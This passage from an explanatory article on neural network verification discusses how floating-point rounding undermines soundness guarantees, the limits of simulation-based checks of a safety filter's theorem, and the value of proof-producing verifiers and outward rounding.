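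*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can correctly bound a network's outputs in real-number arithmetic and still fail to bound the outputs of the deployed network. The paper reports this weakness in every verifier tested.

In ordinary networks, rounding usually changes only the last few digits. This matters when an output comes very close to a required limit, as the effect of the tolerance in VNN-COMP suggests. A requirement with some margin avoids most of the problem. Samples can help because they include the effects of rounding, but they should come from the same hardware and software that will run the network.

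### 100,000 simulations and a theorem

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned network to predict where a controlled system can go. For each future time step, its first theorem gives an ellipsoid that contains every state the system can reach under limited random disturbances. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the network's predictions are accurate.

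The paper tests its theorem with 100,000 simulations of a cart balancing a pole, all started from the same state. All the simulated states were inside the ellipsoids, and the paper describes this result as "verifying Theorem 1". It also says the simulated states are only "an approximation" of the set of reachable states, and that the experiment assumes the constants in the theorem are known and the network is accurate in the region tested.

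The theorem covers every sequence of disturbances up to a maximum size, but the simulations drew theirs at random from a bell curve cut off at that maximum. In any given direction, fewer than one disturbance in a thousand reaches at least 90% of the maximum. Fewer than one run in a million has two such disturbances in its first two steps, so the 100,000 runs almost certainly contain nothing close to the worst case over several steps.

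The simulations also agreed well with a simpler set of ellipsoids for which Frauenknecht and colleagues give no guarantee, so this test does little to distinguish a proven bound from an unproven one. It does show that the program has no gross error in this example, but the support for the theorem is its proof.

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) are more careful with a similar result in *ConDR*. They train a network to recognise states from which a vehicle could be forced into a collision. If the network violates a certain equation by at most δ everywhere, shifting its safety boundary by an amount proportional to δ catches every unsafe state. They note that a value of δ from finitely many samples "can only be a probabilistic estimate". The diffusion-sorption network described earlier shows how poor such an estimate can be.

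### What can establish soundness

A mathematical proof can show that a method is sound for every network it covers, but published proofs can contain mistakes. PT-LiRPA's theorem, for instance, was published in a journal with the wrong exponent. A proof checker such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof, would reject a derivation with such an error. Users still have to trust that the theorem means what they think it means and that the verifier's code follows it. In the case of auto_LiRPA's pooling bug, the code did not, because it relied on an assumption that was false for some networks.

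*Proof-producing verifiers* remove most of the need to trust their code. With each "verified" result, they output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the lower bound of −38 on the two-input network, the proof could list the four parts of the box and the slopes used on each. The checker would confirm that the parts cover the whole box, recompute the four linear bounds and find their minimums. A wrong bound would fail this check, so it would not matter how the verifier found the slopes or whether it had bugs.

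The checker must be correct, receive the right network, box and requirement, and account for rounding in its own calculations. Zhou and colleagues note that existing tools of this kind work only with a specific verifier, so they cannot check the results of most others. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP.

*Outward rounding* protects a verifier from its own rounding errors. After every operation, the verifier rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up to the nearest numbers the computer can represent. In the example with three numbers, the first addition gives [16,777,216, 16,777,218] and the second gives [0, 2]. This range contains both the exact sum, 1, and the deployed neuron's result, 0.

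If the verifier adds the two large numbers first, no rounding is needed and the range is [1, 1], which excludes the deployed result. Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding always gives a sound range for the real-number result. For the floating-point result, their guarantee also requires knowing an order of operations that gives the smallest or largest value. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next, so this condition is hard to meet in practice.
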